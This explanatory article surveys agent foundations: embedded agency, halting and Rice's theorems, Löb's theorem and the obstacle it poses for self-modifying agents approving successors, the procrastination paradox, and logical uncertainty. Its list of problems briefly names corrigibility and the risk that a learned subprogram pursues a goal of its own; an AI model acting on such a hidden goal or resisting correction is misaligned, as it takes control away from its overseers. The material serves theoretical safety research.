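# Foundational problems of artificial general intelligence that may have no solution

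## Which problems are these, and what would it mean for one to have no solution?

Agent foundations is the mostly mathematical study of what reasoning and goal-directed action are for a system that is part of the world it reasons about and acts in. The field took much of its present shape in the 2010s at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers were thinking about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason about almost anything a person can. Its questions include whether a reasoner can trust its own reasoning and what it means for it to weigh an option it will not take. Nobody has fully answered these questions, and some may have no full answer.

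An *agent*, in this literature, is anything that takes in information and chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a program that picks routes for a courier. Its *utility function* assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If the courier cares only about time, the utility can be the travel time in minutes with a minus sign. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 90 minutes with probability 0.2, while the back road always takes 45. The motorway's expected utility is −(0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90) = −42 and the back road's is −45, so an agent that maximizes expected utility takes the motorway.

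That recipe is complete for route planning, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014) pointed out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that it leaves most things open for an agent acting in the real world. Which possible worlds should the agent consider? How does it identify its available actions, and how does it determine what "would happen" if it took an action that it will not in fact take? These questions don't arise for the courier program, because a person drew up the list of routes and the map doesn't include the program itself.

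Demski and Garrabrant (2019) drew the contrast with two characters in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy is an *embedded agent*. She is part of the world she is trying to change, smaller than it, and able to reason about and change herself. She has no fixed channels for input and output, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. A household robot that could knock over the computer it runs on is in Emmy's position.

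Theorists understand Alexei fairly well. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, gives some probability to every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable (no program could carry it out, even with unlimited time), so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers, and theorists have no comparable model of Emmy.

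Several of the problems concern proof in a *formal system*, which is a set of axioms and rules from which a machine can list every provable sentence. For example, a system might have the axiom "0 is even" and the rule "if n is even, so is n + 2". The machine then lists "0 is even", "2 is even" and so on without end. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is also a formal system, and it can express statements about what computer programs do. An agent that needs certainty about software, including its own code, can therefore search for a proof.

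### The two lists of problems

Soares and Fallenstein named fifteen problems. They called the last one philosophical and the others technical.

| Part of the agenda | Problem | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents | Naturalized induction | How should an agent learn about a world that contains it and computes it? |
| | Ontology identification | How can an agent find the things its goal mentions, such as diamonds, in a world-model with quite different building blocks? |
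| | Theory of counterfactuals | Which procedure always identifies the best action, given that the agent will take only one? |
| | Logical counterfactuals | If a fixed computation had given another output, which other computations would have changed with it? |
| | Impossible possibilities | How can a reasoner with limited time approximate probabilities over complete theories of logic? |
| | Logical priors | How probable should a mathematical sentence be before anyone tries to prove it? |
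| | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason about a smarter one, whose actions it cannot work out in advance? |
| | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust another that reasons as it does, without paradoxes of self-reference? |
| Tolerance of error | Corrigibility | What reasoning would reflect the fact that an agent may have dangerous flaws, and so leave it open to correction? |
| | Utility indifference | Can an agent switch preferences on demand and have no incentive to cause or prevent the switch? |
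| | Domesticity | What would safely give an agent an incentive to have little impact? |
| Choice of goal | Multi-level world-models | How can an agent build models at several levels of detail from sense data? |
| | Ambiguity identification | Which dimensions do the training data neglect? |
| | Operator modeling | How can an agent model a person and extract the person's preferences from the model? |
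| | Normative uncertainty | What ought one to do when unsure what one ought to do? |

Demski and Garrabrant described their list as largely a refactoring of the 2014 list, and they grouped the problems by which feature of Emmy's situation causes them. *Decision theory* covers counterfactuals, worlds that contain copies or good predictors of the agent, and the difficulty of making commitments before one has thought of all the possibilities. *Embedded world-models* covers logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things already known), models at different levels of detail, naturalized induction, reasoning about how many copies of oneself exist, and the "grain of truth" problem, which arises because the true world may not be among the hypotheses an agent can hold. *Robust delegation* is about handing work to a more capable successor, including one's later self. It covers Vingean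 reflection, corrigibility, and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. *Subsystem alignment*, which has no real counterpart in the 2014 list, covers the risk that an agent that solves problems by searching a large space of programs will find a program that pursues some goal of its own.

The two papers differ more in motive than in content. Soares and Fallenstein wanted tools for building safe systems. Demski and Garrabrant presented an intellectual puzzle. They worried that people would build powerful systems using the wrong basic concepts, and said they did not imagine a future AI doing harm because it was "bad at counterfactuals".

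### Five things "unsolvable" can mean

Soares and Fallenstein expected progress on their problems but thought it "less clear whether they can be fully solved". That doubt could mean several things, and a sensible researcher would respond to each differently.

Sometimes a proof shows that nothing can meet every condition in a problem's formulation. The problem is then unsolvable as stated, but special cases may still be solvable, and so may the general problem if a condition is relaxed. For example, no method that uses only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. Those tools can trisect a right angle, however, and putting two marks on the ruler makes it possible to trisect any angle.

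Conditions that each seem reasonable can conflict. Suppose three friends want a rule for ranking three restaurants. The rule should put one restaurant above another whenever most of the friends do, and it should always produce a ranking. Now let Ann's order be curry, pizza, noodles; Bo's pizza, noodles, curry; and Cy's noodles, curry, pizza. Two of the three prefer curry to pizza, two prefer pizza to noodles, and two prefer noodles to curry, so no ranking can match all three majorities. Logically, this is no different from trisection, since in both cases nothing satisfies all the conditions. In practice it feels different, because the friends could drop any of the conditions, and the proof turns a search for the answer into a choice about what to give up.

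Other problems are ill-posed, meaning that the question does not specify what would count as a correct answer. For example, the number after 1, 2, 4 is 8 if the numbers double and 7 if the gaps grow by one, and further thought will not settle which is right. Demski and Garrabrant entertained the suspicion that counterfactuals are like this, and that agents simply invent them without any being correct. They did not think this would remove the puzzle, because intelligent agents do *something* when they make decisions, and a theory should be able to describe it.

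Chess is solvable in principle. Following every line of play to its end and working backwards would give the best move in any position, but the full tree of games is far too large for any computer to build. Chess could reasonably be called unsolvable for that reason, yet Soares and Fallenstein used it to show that a method can be useful even if it is impossible to carry out. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's idealized description of the game as a tree to search, published in 1950, showed what a chess machine would be trying to do, and practical programs approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein hoped for an equally useful impossible method for general intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant share the hope but doubt that AIXI is that method, because AIXI has to be larger than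 its world, and an agent embedded in its world faces problems that differ in kind from the one AIXI solves.

Some problems are merely unsolved. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still counted it as open in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. An unsolved problem may turn out to be like trisection or like chess, or somebody may solve it.

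*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) uses a different classification, sorting several dozen results by the mechanism behind them: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability. The tradeoff category, which includes Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, corresponds to the restaurant case, and intractability roughly corresponds to the chess case. Indistinguishability is easy to confuse with ill-posedness. If someone reports that two dice add up to seven, nobody can recover the two faces from the total, even though the dice did land in a definite way. In the 1, 2, 4 case, there was never such a fact to recover. In the induction category, finite experience fails to rule out enough models. The deduction category includes three theorems that come up constantly in arguments about agents and that people often take to cover more than they do.

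### What three theorems cover

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the idea behind all three with an example. Someone has to draw an accurate map of a road that is still being built. The builders will read the map and then deliberately build the road differently, so no map will be accurate, however good the mapmaker is.

Alan Turing's 1936 version concerns the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever on a given input. Turing proved that no program gives the right answer in every case. Suppose one did, and call it H. Then anyone could write a program D that takes the text of a program p as its input and does the following.

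1. D runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
2. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

When D is given its own text, it loops if H outputs "halts" for this case and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

The theorem rules out a single method that correctly decides whether every program halts. It does not rule out proving whether a particular program halts. A program that prints "hello" and ends plainly halts, and a person can prove the same of many far more complicated programs. A checker can also be correct on a large class of programs and output "don't know" for the rest. But any checker that always answers "halts" or "doesn't halt" will be wrong about some program, and the proof shows how to construct such a program.

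In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to nearly every other question about program behaviour. By *Rice's theorem*, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. One such property is "outputs 0 on at least one input". For any program p and input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, silently runs p on x, and then outputs 0. The new program has the property exactly when p halts on x, so a perfect checker for the property would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the code contains an "if" statement, which is easy to check. As with halting, it also allows checkers that reject some programs with the property but never accept one without it. Whether the theorem counts against safe AI is a separate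 question with its own literature.

Restricting the class to programs of some fixed length L, of which there are finitely many, does not solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant worked through a case in which a program prints a stream of digits, where every 1 is fine and a single 0 is a catastrophe, and the only way to test it is to watch. Among the programs of length L that eventually print a 0, one takes the longest to do so. Anyone who watched for that long and saw only 1s could trust the program completely. The wait is finite for every L, but as L increases it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Averaging over all programs of that length does not help either, since the average still grows faster than any such function after dividing by an exponential.

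*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* is that no consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. A machine that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic and stops if "0 = 1" appears will run forever exactly if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the machine will run forever. The limit here does apply to one particular program, but only for a particular system. Set theory, which is stronger, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem also gives no reason to think that arithmetic is inconsistent. The problem for agents is that one relying on proofs cannot verify the reasoning of another that uses the same system. Löb's theorem, a later and more general result, sharpens this difficulty.

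### Limits that rest on a conjecture

Those three proofs rely on no unproved assumptions, unlike much of what computer scientists believe about how hard problems are. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark several entries in their catalogue of impossibility results as unproved. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that the field lacks the tools to prove strong limits outright, so it derives them from hypotheses. He named two of the bolder ones, the strong exponential-time hypothesis and the unique games conjecture. He granted that nobody could be completely confident in them, but thought a disproof unlikely in the near future.

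The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition has a form like "A or not-B or C". Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. The strong version adds that, as the conditions in such problems get longer, the best possible running time approaches that of trying every setting.

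On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes both. Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it runs in roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ time. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input.

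A long list of hardness results had assumed one hypothesis or the other, including the result that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time. These results lost their support, but Fortnow cautioned that the consequences of a failed hypothesis may still hold. The new algorithm also does not help with many related problems, including the travelling salesman problem. In practice, 3-SAT is as hard as it was. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of the algorithm with the best bound tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

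Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft that Gasarch wrote about two years before the refutation. In it, he explains why he believed a similar conjecture, that no algorithm is much faster than the known ones at finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find a faster one, which he noted is not mathematical evidence, and his own opinion.

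Such opinions are sometimes right. OpenAI proved the unique games conjecture, the other bold assumption on Fortnow's 2016 list, and he announced the proof in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), three weeks before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved. In November OpenAI also proved that its own recent method for multiplying matrices with arithmetic circuits, which takes about $n^{2.25}$ steps, is essentially the best possible. Gasarch admitted in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that a proof of this had never occurred to him, though he would have started to believe in the limit if nobody had beaten that exponent for 35 days. He compared the case to trisection, which people "knew" to be impossible long before they had a proof or even an idea of what one would look like.

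A history of failed attempts on one of the problems in agent foundations is evidence of this weaker sort, and the problem may or may not turn out to have a solution. The halting problem has none, because Turing's argument covers every possible checker, including those nobody has found yet. For any checker, it shows how to construct a program on which that checker fails. People can still dispute whether an agent, or the people building one, ever needed a checker that is right about every program.

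## Can an agent prove that its own reasoning is sound?

An agent that rewrites its own code can look for a proof about one rewrite at a time and ignore any rewrite for which it finds none, so it does not need a checker that is right about every program. Schmidhuber (2003) designed a self-improving program around this idea in *Gödel Machines*.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, possibly a poor one, and a program that searches for proofs. It also contains a utility function that takes computing time into account, and axioms that describe this function, the machine's hardware, its initial code, and whatever its designers know about the environment. The search program generates candidate rewrites of the machine's code and tries to prove that making a given rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds such a proof, the machine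 makes the rewrite, which may replace the search program itself. Leaving the code as it is would include continuing the search and making any better rewrite found later. The proof therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber concluded that the rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources. He accepted that the machine must pass over improvements it cannot prove, and remarked that humans could not do much in such cases either.

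But many useful rewrites produce a new version that keeps searching for proofs and acting on them. To approve such a rewrite, the current version has to reason about proofs that nobody has found yet, and Löb's theorem, published in 1955, limits what it can conclude about them.

### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. S is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Numbers can encode proofs, so "S proves P" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians abbreviate as □P. The sentence □P → P means "if S proves P, then P is true".

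The logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability. Martin Löb answered with a more general result: **if S proves □P → P, then S proves P**. S can prove that P is true if provable in S only when it can already prove P.

The derivation uses three conditions on provability:

- **Condition 1.** If S proves A, then S proves □A, because S can check a finished proof.
- **Condition 2.** S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
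- **Condition 3.** S proves □A → □□A, which is the first condition stated and proved inside S.

It also needs a self-referential sentence L, which amounts to "if S proves this sentence, then P". Gödel's method of encoding sentences as numbers supplies an L for every P, and S proves that L is equivalent to □L → P. Now suppose that S proves □P → P. Then S proves each of these lines:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
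|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | What L means |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Condition 1, from line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | Condition 2, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Condition 2, applied to the end of line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Condition 3 |
| 6 | □L → □P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | The supposition |
| 8 | □L → P | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Line 8 is what L means |
| 10 | □L | Condition 1, from line 9 |
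| 11 | P | Lines 8 and 10 |

Gödel's second theorem is the case in which P is "0 = 1". In that case, □P → P means that S never proves 0 = 1, so if S proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

The theorem causes no trouble when an actual proof of P is available, because S can check the proof and conclude P. But S cannot prove in advance that any proof of P would be right, unless it can already prove P.

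### A successor that follows the same rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares worked through a version in which the agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted "suggester". The suggester can propose another action, along with a proof in S that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback. People can be confident in this design without predicting the suggestions, provided they believe that what S proves is true.

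Suppose an agent like this controls the gates of a dam, and the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The agent cannot work out which gate settings the successor will choose, and it would have less need of a successor if it could. But it can read the successor's code and try to reason as follows, where "safe" means at least as good as leaving the gates alone.

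1. Unless the successor leaves the gates alone, it will choose a setting only if S proves that the setting is safe.
2. If S proves that a setting is safe, then it is safe.
3. So whatever the successor chooses will be safe.

Step 1 follows from the code. Step 2 is □P → P, with "this setting is safe" as P, and the agent needs it for every possible setting because it doesn't know which one will come up. By Löb's theorem, S proves step 2 for a given setting only if S already proves that the setting is safe. So the agent can prove step 2 for every setting only if it can prove that every setting is safe, including opening all the gates during a flood. Because it can't prove this, it has to reject the successor, even though its designers used the same three steps to approve the agent itself, a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

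The obstacle also affects Gödel machines. Fallenstein and Soares note that their design essentially becomes a Gödel machine if the fallback is to keep choosing actions in the same way, and that this fallback makes it very hard for the suggester to prove what it needs to.

The agent could insist on seeing each proof before the successor acts. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine whose assistant reports that it has proved some sentence A. Even if the machine knows exactly how the assistant reasons, it still has to get the proof and check every line. This is sometimes impossible, because a short argument can show that a proof exists even when writing out the proof would take an astronomical number of lines.

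Weaver gives two cases in which it is not enough to change the rule so that the machine may act on "S proves A" as well as on A. In the first, the machine can prove "either A is true or S proves A" but cannot prove either half. In the second, the machine needs a general claim, "A(n) holds for every n", but can prove only that S proves each instance of it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some system could always get from a proof that it can prove every instance of a claim to the general claim itself. Weaver shows that no consistent system containing arithmetic can. Let S be a system containing arithmetic, and let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof in S that 0 = 1". For any n, either A(n) is true, and S can check that, or n encodes such a proof, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything. Either way, S proves A(n). S can carry out this argument, so it proves that it proves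 every instance. If S could then move to the general claim, it would have proved its own consistency.

### The button that nobody presses

Adding the missing trust to S as an axiom makes the system inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. Self-reference makes it possible to write such an axiom, which is the principle that whatever S proves (with the new axiom included) is true. Fallenstein and Soares show what goes wrong with hardly any mention of formal systems.

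Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it will be in the same position the next day. It reasons: "If I don't press it today, then tomorrow I will either press it or have found a sound argument that it will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so I can leave it today." The same argument is available every day, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

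An agent that relies on ordinary set theory does press the button, because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that its later self's reasoning will be right. A good solution to the obstacle therefore has to let the agent trust its successors more, but not so much that it procrastinates. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically help, since Fallenstein and Soares mention a probabilistic system that runs into almost the same paradox.

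A comment on the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that there is nothing to solve, because each day's argument depends on the next day's and none stands on its own. If the chain of successors must end, either because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a countdown, then some agent presses the button. That diagnosis is correct, but a countdown also limits how many times an agent can replace itself.

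### Successors with weaker axioms

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a countdown of this kind. Let T₀ be an ordinary system such as set theory. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ is T₁ plus axioms that whatever T₁ proves is true. None of these systems includes such axioms about itself.

The dam's controller uses T₂. It considers replacing itself with a faster controller that acts only on proofs in T₁. To approve the replacement, it needs the statement "if T₁ proves that a setting is safe, then it is safe". That is an axiom of T₂, so the replacement goes ahead. The T₁ controller can approve a T₀ controller in the same way. But the T₀ controller can't approve even a copy of itself on better hardware, because T₀ has no axiom saying that the settings T₀ proves safe are safe. It can still operate the gates, but it can't use this argument to approve another successor.

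Starting at T₇ allows seven rewrites, and starting at T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand. Each new controller may run faster than the last, but it accepts fewer mathematical arguments. If the numbering continued into the ordinals, which mathematicians use to count past infinity, an agent could decide later how long the countdown should be. The countdown would still end, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

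Fallenstein and Soares found it more promising to limit the kinds of claims on which an agent trusts its successor. For claims that something never happens, they report, there are endless sequences of sound systems in which each system trusts the next. To build one, let Uₙ be Peano arithmetic plus one axiom: "If no number up to n encodes a contradiction in set theory, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent." The technique that produces the sentence L makes this definition legitimate, even though it looks circular. For any particular n, Uₙ can check the numbers up to n one at a time, so it proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

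It may seem suspicious that this can go on forever, but there is a proof that every Uₙ is consistent as long as set theory is. Suppose that U₅, say, were inconsistent. Set theory could prove this by writing out the contradiction. However, set theory can also prove that *if set theory is inconsistent, then U₅ is consistent*, as follows:

- If set theory is inconsistent, some smallest number m encodes a contradiction in it. This m is greater than 5, because set theory can check the numbers up to 5 directly.
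- The "if" part of Uₘ's axiom is then false, so the axiom is trivially true. Uₘ adds nothing to Peano arithmetic and is consistent.
- Uₘ₋₁ adds only the true statement that Uₘ is consistent, so Uₘ₋₁ is consistent too. Repeating this step leads down to U₅.

Set theory would then prove that U₅ is inconsistent, and also that if set theory is inconsistent, U₅ is consistent. From these two results, set theory would prove that it is itself consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency.

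Consistency is enough to trust a proof that something never happens. Suppose a computer could simulate the dam step by step, and Uₙ₊₁ proves that water never spills over the top. If that were false, water would spill over at some particular step. Uₙ₊₁ could then also prove that it spills, by running the simulation up to that step, and would be inconsistent. Since Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, Uₙ can conclude that the water never spills over. A controller that uses U₀ can therefore approve one that uses U₁, which can approve one that uses U₂, and so on without end.

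Claims that something will *eventually* happen are different, because no finite number of observations can refute them. An endless sequence of sound systems cannot extend this kind of trust to such claims. If it could, each agent in the button story could prove that a later agent would press the button, so none would press it and all would have proved something false. Agents that value later rewards less are in a better position. If the rewards on successive days have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the tenth day is worth at most 1/1024 in total. Fallenstein and Soares used this to restate the comparison between two plans as a claim about every finite stage, which is the kind of claim an agent can trust its successor about.

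Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also includes a construction called parametric polymorphism, in which the agent and its successor use exactly the same axioms. These include a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. Under the trust axioms, if κ is greater than 0, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose each controller acts only if it can prove that the dam will be safe for the next κ steps. The current controller can then conclude that the dam will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. If it can also show that the handover step is safe, it has the proof it needs for κ steps. The system stays consistent because its axioms are true whichever whole number κ stands for. The trust axioms have no content when κ is 0, and if the axioms are true for one value of κ, they are also true for the next. The agent's goals are again limited, because it can guarantee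 safety for κ steps but not that something will happen eventually.

### Accepting a claim without calling it true

Weaver tried to keep trust general by having a system trust that its theorems are "assertible" rather than that they are true. He adds a predicate for this, and a sentence is assertible when there is a perfect rational justification for it. The system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but not A from "A is assertible". It proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver also shows that if the arithmetic he starts from is sound, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible.

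If the machine may act whenever the sentence it needs is assertible, the earlier difficulties disappear. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine can conclude that A is assertible without reading the proof. If the machine has proved "either A is true or S proves A", then A is assertible in either case. If S proves every instance of a general claim, then every instance is assertible, and Weaver's axioms allow the machine to infer the general claim from this.

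A sentence L* that says "L* is not assertible" shows why the restrictions are necessary. If L* holds, then it is assertible, which contradicts what it says. So the system proves that L* is false. With a general rule that assertible sentences are true, the system could then infer that L*, being false, isn't assertible. But that is what L* says, so L* would be both true and false. Weaver also has to give up the law of excluded middle (that every sentence is either true or false) for sentences about assertibility, because that law would let the system prove that a contradiction is assertible.

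For a chain of successors, the ban on moving from "assertible" to "true" is the more serious problem. If the successor also acts on assertibility, it will choose a gate setting once it has proved that "this setting is safe" is assertible. The current controller can then conclude only that it is *assertible that it is assertible* that the setting is safe, which is weaker than what its own rule requires. People could tell the controller to accept two layers of assertibility, and Weaver's theorem implies that this is harmless for claims of arithmetic. But the successor would then accept two layers as well, so the controller would need three.

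### Dropping one of Löb's conditions

The derivation of Löb's theorem uses all three provability conditions, so another option is to give one up. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tried this with logics of knowledge and belief. If □P means "the agent knows P", the conditions require that the agent knows every theorem of its logic, knows whatever follows from what it knows, and, when it knows something, knows that it knows it. S5, the most common logic of knowledge, satisfies all three and adds the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. With that axiom, line 7 of the derivation holds for every P, so an agent that can form self-referential sentences knows every sentence, true or false.

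Ahrenbach drops Condition 3, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. In his main logic, an agent believes something only if it can't rule out that it knows it. The derivation now fails at line 5.

This does not rescue the axiom that knowledge is always true. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, gives a shorter argument for provability that does not use Condition 3, and the same argument works for knowledge. Let G be the sentence "the agent does not know G". If the agent knew G, then G would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know G. This is G itself, so the logic has proved G, and by Condition 1 the agent knows it. Ahrenbach's logics keep Condition 1 and the axiom that knowledge is true, and he insists that agents like humans must be able to express self-referential sentences. Once they can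 express G, his account of knowledge is inconsistent, even though Löb's theorem no longer follows from it.

This argument does not apply to his account of belief, which does not assume that beliefs are true. For the same reason, the account is of little use to the dam's controller, which needs to infer "this is safe" from "my successor has concluded that this is safe". Belief may also face further problems. The contradiction about knowledge belongs to a family of paradoxes that philosophers have studied since the 1960s, and Schwarz describes a related one that does not assume that what one accepts is true.

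Ahrenbach also considers giving up the truth axiom and keeping Löb's theorem. He thinks this would need a philosophical defence he is not prepared to give, though he notes that programs can use Löb's theorem to cooperate with each other.

### Keeping the trust outside the logic

Another view is that the obstacle was never real. Nobody can prove from first principles that their own reasoning is sound, and people reason anyway. They trust that their logic fits the world, although the logic itself does not prove this. On this view, an agent could do the same. It would use S to produce proofs and believe, outside S, that proofs in S are reliable. It would then have no more reason to doubt a successor's proof than one of its own.

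Critics reply that this restates the obstacle. If the belief that S is sound affects which successors the agent approves, then the agent is relying on a stronger system, S plus "S is sound". It can use that system to approve successors that rely on S alone, but not successors that also rely on the belief that S is sound, including copies of itself. If the belief doesn't affect what the agent approves, it is hard to see how it helps.

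Defenders can answer that the successor need only produce proofs in S, which the agent can agree to act on. This lets the agent delegate the work of proving things, but it doesn't justify letting a successor make its own decisions, which is the kind of delegation the obstacle was about. The critics seem right about the agent in the original problem, which has to justify every decision with a proof, but the defenders are right that designers don't have to build that agent. They could program the dam's controller to accept any successor that checks proofs in S before acting. The designers would then be judging for themselves that S is sound, and the controller wouldn't need to prove it. But such a rule covers only the kinds of successor its designers thought of, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent was supposed to judge unfamiliar designs for itself. If the controller's goal were to get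 the button pressed, it could also follow the rule and keep handing the job to successors forever.

A recent proposal in programming-language research is close to the designers' approach. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that programs able to modify themselves should have to supply a proof with each modification, so that properties of the whole system can be proved. If a fixed checker checks every proof, nobody has to trust a proof in advance. The difficulty would return if the program tried to replace the checker with a stronger one and had to justify the change using only proofs the old checker accepts.

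The original problem is to build an agent that can prove, in a consistent system containing arithmetic, that everything provable in that system is true. Löb's theorem shows that no such agent can exist, so a designer has to give up one of the conditions. The mildest concession so far is for the agent to trust its successors only about what will never happen, which still allows an unlimited number of rewrites. No one yet knows whether that is enough for an agent that is also uncertain about the world. Fallenstein and Soares conceded that formal logic is an unrealistic way to reason about physical surroundings, but they expected self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence in the code of a later version.

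## Can an agent hold sensible beliefs about mathematics and about itself?

Even in mathematics, people act on claims they haven't proved. Suppose someone offers a bet on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Anyone who can't calculate the digit in time would sensibly put the probability at about 10%. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability theory forbids that answer. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical fact, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same law sets the probability at 0.

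These laws assume *logical omniscience*, which means that the agent already knows every consequence of what it knows. An agent that follows them can be unsure how a coin landed, because thinking can't reveal that, but it can't have *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty that thought alone could remove.

Philosophers often defend the laws of probability by pointing to the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose an agent will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit buys the ticket if it is a 7 and sells it if it isn't, so the agent loses either way. But this shows only that the bookmaker has done more arithmetic than the agent. An agent could avoid every such loss only by being logically omniscient, as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990.

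Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that an agent has to respect an implication only after proving it. This rule allows the agent to give the digit a probability of 10%, but it equally allows 90%. A better theory has to specify which probabilities are reasonable before the agent finds a proof.

### A sentence about the agent's own probability

An embedded agent also has beliefs about itself, and these can cause a contradiction even if it has unlimited time to think. Let G be the sentence "The agent's probability for G is below one half". Suppose the agent obeys the laws of probability and always knows its own probabilities exactly.

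- If its probability for G is below one half, the agent is certain of this. That is what G states, so its probability for G must be 1.
- If its probability for G is one half or more, the agent is certain of that too. G is then false, so its probability for G must be 0.

No number works. The agent has to give up exact self-knowledge, or the laws of probability, or having a probability for G at all.

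G resembles the sentence used to prove Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no language containing arithmetic can define its own truth. Suppose a formula True(x) held of a sentence's code number exactly when the sentence was true. Gödel's method would then produce a sentence equivalent to "This sentence is not True", which would be true exactly if it were not true. Arithmetic therefore cannot define which of its sentences are true, although it can define which are provable in a formal system. G leads to the same problem when probabilities replace truth.

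Logicians have usually responded with a hierarchy of languages, each defining truth for the one below, or by letting some sentences be neither true nor false. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Their agent knows its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, they require that

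if $a < P(\varphi) < b$, then $P(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}) = 1$.

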